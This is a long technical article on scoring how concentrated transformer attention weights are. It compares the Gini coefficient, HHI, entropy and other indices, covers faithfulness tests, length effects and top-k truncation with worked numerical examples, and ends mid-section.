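# Measuring how concentrated attention is in transformer language models: Gini coefficient, HHI, attention rollout and gradient-based attribution

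## Attention weights and how their concentration is scored

The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, was introduced for machine translation by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is attention. At each position in a text, a transformer language model computes a set of attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from the tokens it has read so far. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer computes about 500 million of these weights for a text of 1,000 tokens. That is too many to inspect individually, so researchers often summarize their concentration in one number, which shows whether a few tokens hold most of the weight or many tokens share it about equally.

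### How a transformer computes attention weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the base version of the 2017 model), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward network, which processes each position on its own.

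Inside the attention block, learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three new ones: a query, a key and a value vector. To compute the weights for position i, an attention head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key of every token available to it. A large dot product means a good match. The head divides each product by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The output of the head is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

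$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The condition j ≤ i in both sums is the causal mask. Decoder-only transformers, described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), generate text one token at a time and may use only earlier tokens to predict the next one. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens, including itself.

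Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat" and a head that is computing its output at "cat". With invented scores, the row of weights looks like this:

| Token | Score after scaling | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2.71 | 15.03 | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.92 | 2.51 | 0.10 |
| chased | 1.61 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| the | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| cat | 0.41 | 1.51 | 0.06 |

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so the same token has a different row of weights in every head. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the output of the attention block as a sum over heads, which the model then adds to the vector that entered the block. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a token's own vector reaches the next layer even when no head attends to it, by a path that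 the attention matrix does not include.

A row of weights is also an incomplete measure of how much each token contributes. After the first layer, the vector at "dog" contains information from "The", so a weight of 0.10 on that position in layer 20 applies to information from more than one token. The value vectors also affect the result. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) breaks a token's contribution to a head's output into three factors: its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and how closely the value vector and the output align in direction. Suppose the value vector of "The" has length 0.1 and that of "chased" has length 2. The weighted vectors then have lengths 0.06 and 0.40, so "The" adds a much smaller vector despite having three times the weight.

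### What the score is for

The most obvious use of a concentration score is to help explain a model's output. If three tokens hold nearly all the attention weight, the output may depend on those three, and a person checking it would know where to look. The main dispute in this field is whether that inference holds.

Researchers also use concentration to compare heads. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports an experiment that keeps only the k heads with the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated weights, active during generation and sets the output of every other head to zero. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a graded version for image models, in which a head with a higher Gini coefficient counts for more in the final explanation.

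A third group aims to detect errors. In *MAGIC*, Acharya, Oli and colleagues (2026) compute Gini coefficients in two medical models that answer questions about images. They then train a simple classifier on those coefficients to detect hallucinations, which are confident answers that the evidence does not support.

Measuring concentration can also help reduce memory use. During generation, a model stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text. If a few tokens receive almost all the attention weight, an engineer may be able to delete the others' vectors. The method in *Lethe* (2025) prunes the cache on this basis.

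### Sparsity and concentration

Papers on all these uses speak of "sparse attention", but not always in the same sense. Strictly, a row is sparse when many of its weights are zero or negligible, and sparsity is measured by counting those weights. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) compute the share of entries in a head's attention matrix below a threshold and average it over heads and layers. Concentration, by contrast, is how unequally the tokens share the total attention weight.

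Sparsity and concentration can differ completely. A query that spreads its weight evenly over 2,000 tokens gives each of them 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.001, all of those weights count as negligible, so the row is 100% sparse but not concentrated at all. The row for "cat" has no weight below 0.04, so it is 0% sparse, yet one token holds 60% of the weight. Counting negligible weights can also mislead in decoder models, because the formula that Muhtar and colleagues give covers the whole square matrix, and the causal mask alone sets almost half of its entries to zero.

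Softmax rarely gives an unmasked position a weight of exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) argues that, with ordinary softmax, a penalty on the weights leaves small non-zero values through which information still flows. It therefore replaces softmax with "hard" attention, which can switch a connection off.

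The mixed usage comes from Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), which states that "Inequity of distribution is the same as sparsity" and compares counts of zeros with the Gini coefficient as alternative measures of the same property. It criticizes counting non-zero values because a count treats a minute value and a huge one alike. Later work on attention kept this usage. *Lethe* defines attention sparsity as the degree to which attention "is concentrated on a few tokens". *CSAttention* (2026), which presents a way to speed up long-context models, combines both ideas in one sentence, saying that most weights are near zero and few keys carry significant mass.

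That combination may hold in a given model, but it needs measuring. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, separate four things that "sparse attention" can mean: few weights above a threshold, few tokens needed to cover a set share of the weight, a compact way to store the head's output, and unharmed performance on the task. None of these guarantees the next. One of their calculations draws scores independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The number of weights above a suitable threshold then grows only with the logarithm of the text length, but covering 90% of the weight takes about 61% of the tokens. A heat map of such a row would show a few bright cells, but the dim cells together would hold most of the weight.

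### Four choices behind every score

A reported concentration score depends on which weights went into it, which tokens, which index, and what its makers averaged in which order.

The simplest way to measure concentration is to score the attention matrix of one layer. Later layers attend to positions that already mix information from several tokens, so some researchers prefer attention rollout, which multiplies the matrices of successive layers to trace weight back to the input tokens. Others use attribution scores instead of attention weights. These scores measure how much each input token contributed to an output and are often computed from derivatives. The choice of method can change which tokens rank as most important. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between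 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report their assumptions along with the result.

The Gini coefficient depends on which tokens are included. For the full "cat" row, it is 0.504. Without the first token, and with the other four weights rescaled to sum to 1, it drops to 0.325. For the two largest weights alone, again rescaled, it is 0.25. This matters in practice because the first token of a text often acts as an attention sink, drawing heavy weight whatever its meaning. Acharya and colleagues tested a classifier on a set of radiology questions, using Gini coefficients of attention in the model LLaVA-Med-7B. When they calculated the coefficients over the whole attention matrix, the classifier barely beat guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). When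 they used only the weights from response tokens to image tokens, keeping the same index and number of scores per answer, the AUROC rose to 0.71.

The row for "cat" has a Gini coefficient of 0.50, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.42, an effective number of tokens of 2.4 and a top-2 mass of 0.80. Its entropy, divided by the largest value possible for five tokens, is 0.72. Lower entropy means more concentrated attention, whereas a lower Gini coefficient means less. Some papers choose an index for convenience. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation* uses the Gini coefficient rather than entropy because it already lies between 0 and 1 and so combines easily with other scores.

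Every head in every layer has one row of attention weights per query, so scoring a whole model with a single number requires combining these rows. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) computes a Gini coefficient for each query over the tokens that the causal mask allows. The coefficient for a row of i weights can reach at most 1 − 1/i, so the paper divides by that maximum to make short and long rows comparable. It leaves out the first position and averages over queries and heads, then over layers. *LoopVL* (2026), which studies a model that processes images, instead averages the weights over queries first and then computes the Gini coefficient.

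The result can depend on whether attention weights are averaged before or after concentration is scored. Suppose there are two queries and two tokens, and each query puts all its weight on a different token. Scoring each query separately gives maximum concentration. Averaging the two rows first gives each token 0.5, so the Gini coefficient is zero. Acharya and colleagues avoid averaging by flattening each block of weights into one list per head and layer. But each list covers many queries, which give different total weights to the image, so the coefficient also reflects inequality between queries.

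### Faithfulness, plausibility and removal tests

A score can show that three tokens dominate without showing whether the model relies on them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two relevant qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

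Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked. For the same reason, they rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since people can only report whether an explanation looks right. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both definitions and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

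The usual test of faithfulness is to delete or mask the tokens that a method ranks high or low and measure how the output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, defines two scores for this test. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer on the full input x, and let r be the top-ranked tokens.

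$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A model might give "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full film review, 0.30 with the top-ranked words removed, and 0.85 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the top-ranked words raised the probability.

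Both scores need a cut-off for "top-ranked". DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset, and also reported averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. They scored random rankings too, because the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. On reports of clinical trials, the attention weights of a small recurrent network agreed with the human markings far better than chance (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random tokens. The weights were therefore plausible but not faithful, though the network was a poor classifier, and weak models tend to show little difference between any two rankings.

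For models that generate text, Cunningham and Muça Cirone adapt the test by leaving the text in place and setting the value vectors of the chosen tokens to zero in every layer. They then record the change in perplexity, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the actual text.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests assume each token contributes independently of the others. If a review contains two damning sentences and either is enough for a negative verdict, removing one doesn't change the verdict, even if the model used both. Deletion can also produce broken text unlike anything in the training data, so the measured change combines the effect of the broken text with the effect of the missing information.

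Removal tests are therefore best read alongside other evidence. Proofs and calculations establish how an index scores a row of weights, whatever the model. Measurements in trained models show how concentrated the weights are in practice. In experiments, researchers change the weights and see whether the prediction changes. Correlation studies test whether a concentration score rises and falls with a quantity such as the error rate, but they do not establish the cause.

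## Mathematical evidence: what the Gini coefficient and the HHI measure

The Gini coefficient and the HHI are both lowest when every token gets the same weight and highest when one token gets all the weight. Between those extremes, they can rank two rows of attention weights in opposite orders, and they can move in different directions as a text gets longer. These properties follow from the formulas, so they hold for every model.

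If a head attends to ten tokens with weights of 0.70, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, those weights have a Gini coefficient of 0.708 and an HHI of 0.507.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income and wealth. To compute it for a row of n weights, sort them from smallest to largest, multiply each by its rank and add up the products. Acharya and colleagues use this version of the formula, in which a₍ᵢ₎ is the weight with rank i:

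$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,a_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{(i)}} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The ten weights add up to 1 and their ranked sum is 9.04, so the Gini coefficient is 2 × 9.04/10 − 11/10 = 0.708.

The Gini coefficient can also be calculated from the Lorenz curve. With tokens ordered from smallest weight to largest, this curve plots the cumulative share of tokens on the horizontal axis and the cumulative share of attention weight on the vertical axis. In the example, the lowest 60% of tokens hold 10% of the weight and the lowest 90% hold 30%. If all weights were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal. Hurley and Rickard define the Gini coefficient as twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The area under this row's curve is 0.146, the area under the diagonal is 0.5, and twice the difference is again 0.708. *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language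 Models?* (2025), which scores the heads of a GPT-2 model, writes the formula as a sum of heights along this curve. This always gives the same result as the ranked formula.

*Novel measures and estimators of income inequality* (2025) gives a third definition of the coefficient, as the normalized average absolute difference between two randomly chosen observations. Two tokens drawn at random from the row, with repeats allowed, differ in weight by 0.1416 on average. Dividing this difference by 0.2, twice the mean weight, gives 0.708. The paper notes that the coefficient treats all pairwise gaps equally, which can hide where in the distribution the inequality lies.

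### The HHI and the effective number of tokens

The HHI is the sum of the squared shares. Gideon Rosenbluth (1955) credited it, in *Measures of Concentration*, to Orris Herfindahl's dissertation on the steel industry. The economist Albert Hirschman, after whom the index is also named, had used the square root of the same sum, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020).

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\text{HHI}}, \qquad \text{HHI}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{HHI} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

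In the example, the largest weight alone contributes 0.49 of the total of 0.507. The HHI is also a probability: if someone drew two tokens independently, each with a chance equal to its attention weight, they would draw the same token twice 50.7% of the time. (One minus this probability is often called the Gini–Simpson index, which is unrelated to the Gini coefficient despite its name.)

The reciprocal of the HHI is the effective number of tokens, here 1.97. By this measure, the head's attention is as concentrated as an even split between about two tokens. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, a paper on reconstructing signals from few measurements, proposes the same quantity as a stable replacement for counting non-zero entries. This effective number is never larger than that count, and it barely changes when a zero becomes a tiny positive number.

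The normalized HHI runs from 0 to 1 for any n above 1. It is 0.452 for the example.

Some papers use the same sum under another name. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) measure "concentration" as the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a head's attention matrix. The squares in each row add up to that row's HHI, so the result is the square root of the sum of the rows' HHIs. They then rescale it between the smallest and largest values, so the published score no longer gives a number of tokens.

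### How the HHI depends on spread and length

The HHI combines two things: how much the weights vary and how many there are. To separate them, start with the mean weight, which is 1/n because the weights add up to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{HHI}}{n} - \frac{1}{n^2}$$

The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation σ divided by the mean. Dividing by 1/n is the same as multiplying by n, so CV² = n²σ² = n·HHI − 1. Rearranging gives

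$$\text{HHI} = \frac{1 + \text{CV}^2}{n}$$

Rosenbluth states this identity in a footnote. The example has a standard deviation of 0.202 and a mean of 0.1, so CV² is 4.068 and the HHI is 5.068/10, or 0.507. If the number of tokens doubles and the CV stays the same, the HHI halves.

### Entropy and the Hoyer measure

Shannon entropy and the Hoyer measure also appear in work on concentration:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \ln a_i, \qquad \text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - 1/\sqrt{\text{HHI}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

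Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and ln n when all tokens have equal weight. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, divides entropy by ln n by default. The example has an entropy of 1.185, or 0.514 after this division. The effective number of tokens based on entropy is e raised to the power of the entropy, which is 3.27 here. This is well above 1.97 because small weights contribute relatively more to entropy than to a sum of squares.

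The Hoyer measure is 0.813. It depends only on the HHI and n, so it ranks rows of equal length exactly as the HHI does. But the scales differ, so a Hoyer score of 0.81 in one paper can describe the same row as a normalized HHI of 0.45 in another.

### Which weights affect each index most

Suppose a small amount of weight t moves from token i to token j, which has less, and the order of the tokens stays the same. The two indices change by

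$$\Delta G = -\frac{2t\,(r_i - r_j)}{n}, \qquad \Delta \text{HHI} = -2t\,(a_i - a_j - t)$$

where r is a token's rank. The change in the Gini coefficient depends on how many ranks apart the tokens are, and the change in the HHI on the gap between their weights.

In the example, moving 0.01 from the top token to the second lowers the HHI by 0.012 but the Gini coefficient by only 0.002, since the tokens are one rank apart. Moving 0.01 from the second token to one of the two smallest lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.014 and the HHI by only 0.002. The Gini coefficient is therefore sensitive to how a head distributes attention among the many tokens with small weights, while the HHI depends mostly on the top one or two weights. If the nine smaller weights were all equal, at 0.033 each, the HHI would fall only from 0.507 to 0.500, but the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.708 to 0.600.

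This is enough to reverse a ranking. In a row where three tokens hold a third of the weight each and seven hold nothing, the Gini coefficient is higher than in the flattened row, where one token dominates (0.700 against 0.600), but the HHI is lower (0.333 against 0.500). Rosenbluth described the same problem for industries. He plotted the share of output held by the largest firm, the largest two and so on, and noted that when two such curves cross, the word "concentration" is too vague to settle which industry has more of it. The curves for these two rows cross between the second and third tokens.

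### The six criteria of Hurley and Rickard

Papers that use the Gini coefficient can cite in support a mathematical comparison by Hurley and Rickard, who tested fifteen measures against six criteria with names drawn from stories about wealth. They took four of the criteria from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on income inequality and two from a 2004 paper that Rickard co-wrote.

| Criterion | Change to the weights | Required change in the score | Gini | HHI |
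|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some weight from a larger to a smaller one, without swapping their order | Falls | Meets | Meets |
| Scaling | Multiply every weight by the same positive number | None | Meets | Meets |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to every weight | Falls | Meets | Meets |
| Cloning | Add a copy of the whole row | None | Meets | Fails |
| Bill Gates | Keep increasing one weight once it is large enough | Rises | Meets | Meets |
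| Babies | Add a weight of zero | Rises | Meets | Fails |

The Robin Hood criterion is the least controversial one for attention. It requires any measure of concentration to fall when a head shifts weight from a token with more weight to one with less. Counting zeros fails this test because the shift may leave the number of zeros unchanged.

A full row of attention weights always adds up to 1, so rescaling matters only when researchers score part of a row. Without its top token, the example has nine weights that add up to 0.30, and their squares add up to 0.0168. If the weights aren't rescaled, the effective number of tokens comes out as 60, even though there are only nine. After rescaling, the HHI is 0.187 and the effective number is 5.4. The Gini formula already divides by the total, so it doesn't need this step, though *LoopVL* rescales the weights on image tokens to add up to 1 before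 computing either entropy or the Gini coefficient.

Rising Tide corresponds to mixing a row with uniform attention. Adding 0.1 to each of the ten weights and rescaling averages the original row with a uniform one. This halves the Gini coefficient to 0.354 and lowers the HHI to 0.202. Adding a constant to every score before the softmax, rather than to the weights, has no effect because the constant cancels in the division.

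When a head's score for one token keeps rising while its other scores stay fixed, the HHI approaches 1, and the Gini coefficient of a ten-token row approaches its maximum of 0.9.

Cloning and Babies both concern the number of tokens, which the two indices treat differently. Adding a copy of the example row and halving all 20 resulting weights, so that they still add up to 1, leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.708 but lowers the HHI to 0.253 and doubles the effective number to 3.95. Adding a token with zero weight to the original row raises the Gini coefficient to 0.735 and leaves the HHI at 0.507.

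In their preprint, Hurley and Rickard conclude that only the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria. The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning. They also report that their two measures based on Shannon entropy meet none, but this result does not apply to the ordinary entropy of attention weights, because one of those measures squares the values before computing their shares and the other does not convert them to shares. Ordinary entropy, with its sign reversed so that higher means more concentrated, meets the same four criteria as the HHI.

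### An error in the preprint

The list of fifteen doesn't include the HHI by name, but it does include its square root, ℓ²/ℓ¹, which is the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the sum. Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so the HHI meets exactly the same criteria as ℓ²/ℓ¹. The preprint marks ℓ²/ℓ¹ as failing Rising Tide, which contradicts the table above.

The authors' own test pair for this criterion shows that the preprint is wrong. It compares the values 1, 3 and 5 with 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5:

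$$\frac{1^2+3^2+5^2}{9^2} = \frac{35}{81} = 0.432, \qquad \frac{1.5^2+3.5^2+5.5^2}{10.5^2} = \frac{44.75}{110.25} = 0.406$$

The HHI falls, as Rising Tide requires. Its identity with CV explains why this always happens. Adding a constant raises the mean without changing the standard deviation, so CV falls while n stays the same.

The last step of the proof wrongly rearranges the correct inequality into a condition that no positive α can satisfy, where α is the amount added to each value. The correct rearrangement is −2s₁ < nα, where s₁ is the sum of the n values, and this is true for every positive α. The HHI therefore meets four criteria, not three.

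The published version also changes the main result. According to its 2009 abstract, Hurley and Rickard found two measures that meet all six criteria, the Gini coefficient and, for certain settings of p and q, the "pq-mean". In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove that a closely related measure, the PQ Index, also meets all six, and credit Hurley and Rickard with an earlier proof. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists the Gini coefficient and the PQ Index as meeting all six.

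With p = 1 and q = 2, the PQ Index is closely tied to the HHI:

$$I_{1,2} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \cdot \text{HHI}}}$$

This measure rises whenever n·HHI rises, so multiplying the HHI by the number of tokens is enough to meet every criterion. Diao and colleagues explain that they include the length factor to satisfy Cloning. A paper that prefers the Gini coefficient because "only Gini" passes relies on a claim whose authors have since corrected it. For attention, the question is whether a score should include the length factor.

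### Do Cloning and Babies suit attention?

Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies, so if an index meets Robin Hood and Scaling, its score cannot stay the same both when the row is copied and when a zero-weight token is added. We can show this with 11 copies of the ten-token row, which by Cloning have the same score as the original. If we empty one copy by moving each of its weights, in equal parts, to the matching tokens in the other ten, each transfer is Robin Hood in reverse, so the score goes up. This leaves ten full copies and ten zeros, which is the same, apart from scale, as ten copies of the original row with one zero added. By Cloning and Scaling, a single row with one zero added must therefore also score higher than the original.

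Adding a zero-weight token leaves the head's output, a weighted sum of value vectors, unchanged. So does replacing every token with two copies that each have the same value vector and half the weight. We therefore can't use the output to decide which property to give up. The choice depends on whether two copies should count as one token or two.

Hurley and Rickard defend Cloning by arguing that a good measure should converge as more values are drawn from the same distribution, and that Cloning captures this idea. They also call the criterion "somewhat controversial" and accept that it may not suit every application. Their sampling argument fits a large population of incomes better than a prompt. Someone who uses attention to decide which words to check has twice as much to read with four important tokens as with two, even if they make up the same percentage of the text.

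Babies is harder to defend for this purpose. Add 90 tokens with zero weight to the example, and the head still draws on the same ten tokens in the same proportions. The Gini coefficient nevertheless jumps from 0.708 to 0.971. In general, lengthening a row from n to m tokens by adding zeros gives

$$G_m = 1 - \frac{n}{m}\,(1 - G_n)$$

so the coefficient approaches 1 as the text grows, however evenly the head treats the tokens it does attend to. Dividing by the maximum possible value, 1 − 1/n, does not remove the effect: the corrected coefficient still rises from 0.787 to 0.981. The HHI remains 0.507 throughout.

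### What happens as real texts get longer

Softmax does not normally produce exact zeros, so added tokens usually take some weight from the original ones. The amount they take determines whether each index rises or falls. In the table, the first row is the example, and every other row has 100 tokens. The table gives the added tokens' weights before rescaling.

| Row | Gini | HHI | Effective number | Entropy ÷ ln n |
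|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten tokens | 0.708 | 0.507 | 1.97 | 0.514 |
| 90 more tokens at 0 | 0.971 | 0.507 | 1.97 | 0.257 |
| 90 more tokens at 0.001 | 0.882 | 0.427 | 2.34 | 0.379 |
| 90 more tokens at 0.01 | 0.464 | 0.143 | 7.00 | 0.748 |
| Nine more copies of the row | 0.708 | 0.051 | 19.7 | 0.757 |

When each new token gets a weight of 0.001, the Gini coefficient indicates more concentration than before and the HHI indicates less. Both are correct, because many more tokens now have almost no weight, but the top token has also lost some of its own. At 0.01, the added tokens take nearly half the total weight and both indices fall. Entropy divided by ln n still depends on length, since it halves in the second row and rises by about half in the last.

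In theory, HHI should fall as texts become very long. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds some number δ, every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n at the ordinary softmax temperature. The HHI cannot exceed the largest weight, so it is at most e^δ/n and shrinks towards zero as n grows, while entropy approaches its maximum. They also prove that such a δ exists for every head in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary.

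The limit can be too loose to matter in practice. Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average score gap of 5.69 across heads. A head with that gap can't give any token more than about 7% of its weight, so its effective number is at least 13. But the largest gap was 14.78, and for that head the theorem doesn't rule out putting nearly all the weight on one token unless the text is millions of tokens long.

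The theorem does not imply that the Gini coefficient falls towards zero. Suppose the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, as in the calculation by Yang and Li. The Gini coefficient then approaches 0.52 as rows get longer. The effective number of tokens is about 37% of n, or roughly 370 tokens in a text of 1,000 and 3,700 in a text of 10,000. Under this assumption, adding text resembles cloning, because the new tokens have the same mixture of high and low weights.

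*Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) reports a similar pattern in very small trained transformers, with about 300,000 parameters and one head per layer. The researchers trained them on artificial sequences and measured the effective number, which they call the participation ratio, at lengths from 16 to 128 tokens. It grew in proportion to length raised to a power between 0.86 and 1.00, whether or not distant tokens helped with prediction. They dismiss the growth as an artifact of softmax, because even a head that focuses on a fixed set of positions leaves some weight on every other token, and these weights add up.

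That can happen, as the fourth row of the table shows, but another, simpler possibility is that the heads spread their weight almost evenly, in which case the HHI measured a real lack of concentration. The same paper finds that entropy grew with an exponent of about 0.27. Uniform attention over these lengths would give exponents of 0.27 for entropy and exactly 1 for the effective number.

Heads can also avoid the leftover weights altogether. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k tokens share the top score and the rest are far enough below it, only those k get any weight, at any text length. The HHI is then 1/k, and the Gini coefficient is 1 − k/n. For k = 5, the Gini coefficient would be 0.95 at 100 tokens and 0.995 at 1,000, even though the head attends to the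 same five tokens.

### A number of tokens or a percentage

In economics, Rosenbluth distinguished concentration, where a small number of firms hold most of an industry's output, from inequality, where a small percentage of firms hold it. He classed Herfindahl's index as a measure of concentration and the Gini coefficient as a measure of inequality. He argued that an economist who knows only that 10% of firms control 95% of output cannot tell whether that 10% is one firm or a hundred. Other writers call the two properties absolute and relative concentration.

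His extreme case was a monopoly, which has maximum concentration but no inequality because there is only one firm. The exact equivalent in a decoder model is the first token of a text, which can attend only to itself, so its row has an HHI of 1 and a Gini coefficient of 0.

For attention, the HHI is suited to estimating how many tokens hold most of the weight, and the effective number expresses the result as a count of tokens. This is the measure needed to check whether a prediction might rest on three words. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a head spreads its weight over all the tokens available to it, so it is better suited to checking whether the head is selective.

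Absolute and relative measures of concentration can often be converted into each other. Marfels (1971), in *Absolute and Relative Measures of Concentration Reconsidered*, argued that every suitable measure of one kind has a counterpart of the other. By the identity derived earlier, multiplying the HHI by n gives 1 + CV², a measure of relative spread. The Gini coefficient is a relative measure, and n(1 − G) is an absolute counterpart. This quantity runs from 1, when one token has all the weight, to n, when all tokens have equal weight, and adding tokens with zero weight does not change it. In the example, it is 2.92 with either ten or a hundred tokens. Economists call its reciprocal the Rosenbluth index.

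Heads compared at the same position in the same text have the same n, so any disagreement between the Gini coefficient and the HHI comes from how much each measure emphasizes large and small weights. If the prompts differ in length, researchers cannot tell from a change in the Gini coefficient alone whether a head narrowed its attention or there were merely more tokens that received little weight. Reporting n and the effective number as well makes these two cases easier to tell apart. Keeping only the k largest weights would also fix the length, but it would discard the small weights on which the Gini coefficient largely depends.

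## Mathematical evidence: what top-k truncation and averaging do to the scores

When researchers compute concentration scores, they often keep only the k largest attention weights in each row, and they almost always combine the rows of many heads and queries into one number. Both steps change the score even when the model's attention stays the same, and the size of the change follows from arithmetic alone.

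### Why researchers keep only the top k weights

The most practical reason to keep only the largest weights is memory. The number of weights grows with the square of the text length, and *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) reports that analyzing attention takes terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 5 trillion unmasked weights, which take up 10 terabytes at two bytes each. Storing only the 256 largest weights in every row, with their positions, would take about 160 gigabytes.

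A fixed k also gives every row the same number of weights. Entropy tends to grow as a text gets longer, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* supplements its length-adjusted entropy with two alternatives, one over the top k weights and one over the first 256 positions. But the same k can cover very different shares of the total weight. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, derive how many tokens it takes to hold all but a share ε of the weight when scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

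$$\frac{k}{n} \approx 1 - \Phi\big(\sigma + \Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Covering 90% of the weight takes the top 61% of tokens when σ is 1, 24% when σ is 2 and 4% when σ is 3. Under this model, k must grow in proportion to the length of the text to cover the same share of the weight. These percentages are rough guides for real models, because Tzachristas and colleagues found that scores in the language model BERT had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

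The third reason is that the order of the tiny weights softmax leaves on most tokens may be noise. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares how models rank tokens by attention weight before and after further training, in texts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The researchers gave every token below the top 10,000 the same rank so that reshuffling among them would hardly affect the comparison. They chose this cutoff from curves of cumulative weight, which showed that the top 10,000 tokens held most of the weight on average, but they used all visible tokens to calculate entropy.

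### Raw and renormalized truncation

With k = 4, truncation reduces the ten-weight row from the previous section to 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.90. Raw truncation keeps these values. Renormalized truncation divides them by 0.90 so that they add up to 1 again, giving 0.778, 0.111, 0.056 and 0.056.

The division affects the HHI but not the Gini coefficient, which already divides by the total. The Gini coefficient depends instead on whether the six dropped tokens stay in the row as zeros or are removed from it.

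| Weights scored | Gini | HHI | Effective number | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.708 | 0.507 | 1.97 | 1.185 |
| Top four, raw, plus six zeros | 0.822 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.780 |
| Top four, renormalized | 0.556 | 0.623 | 1.60 | 0.761 |

After renormalization, the HHI indicates more concentration than in the full row and the Gini coefficient indicates less. The HHI rises because dropping the six small weights removes only 0.4% of the sum of squares, while dividing the remaining weights by 0.90 raises their squares by 23%. The Gini coefficient falls because much of the inequality in the full row was between the top token and the six that were dropped.

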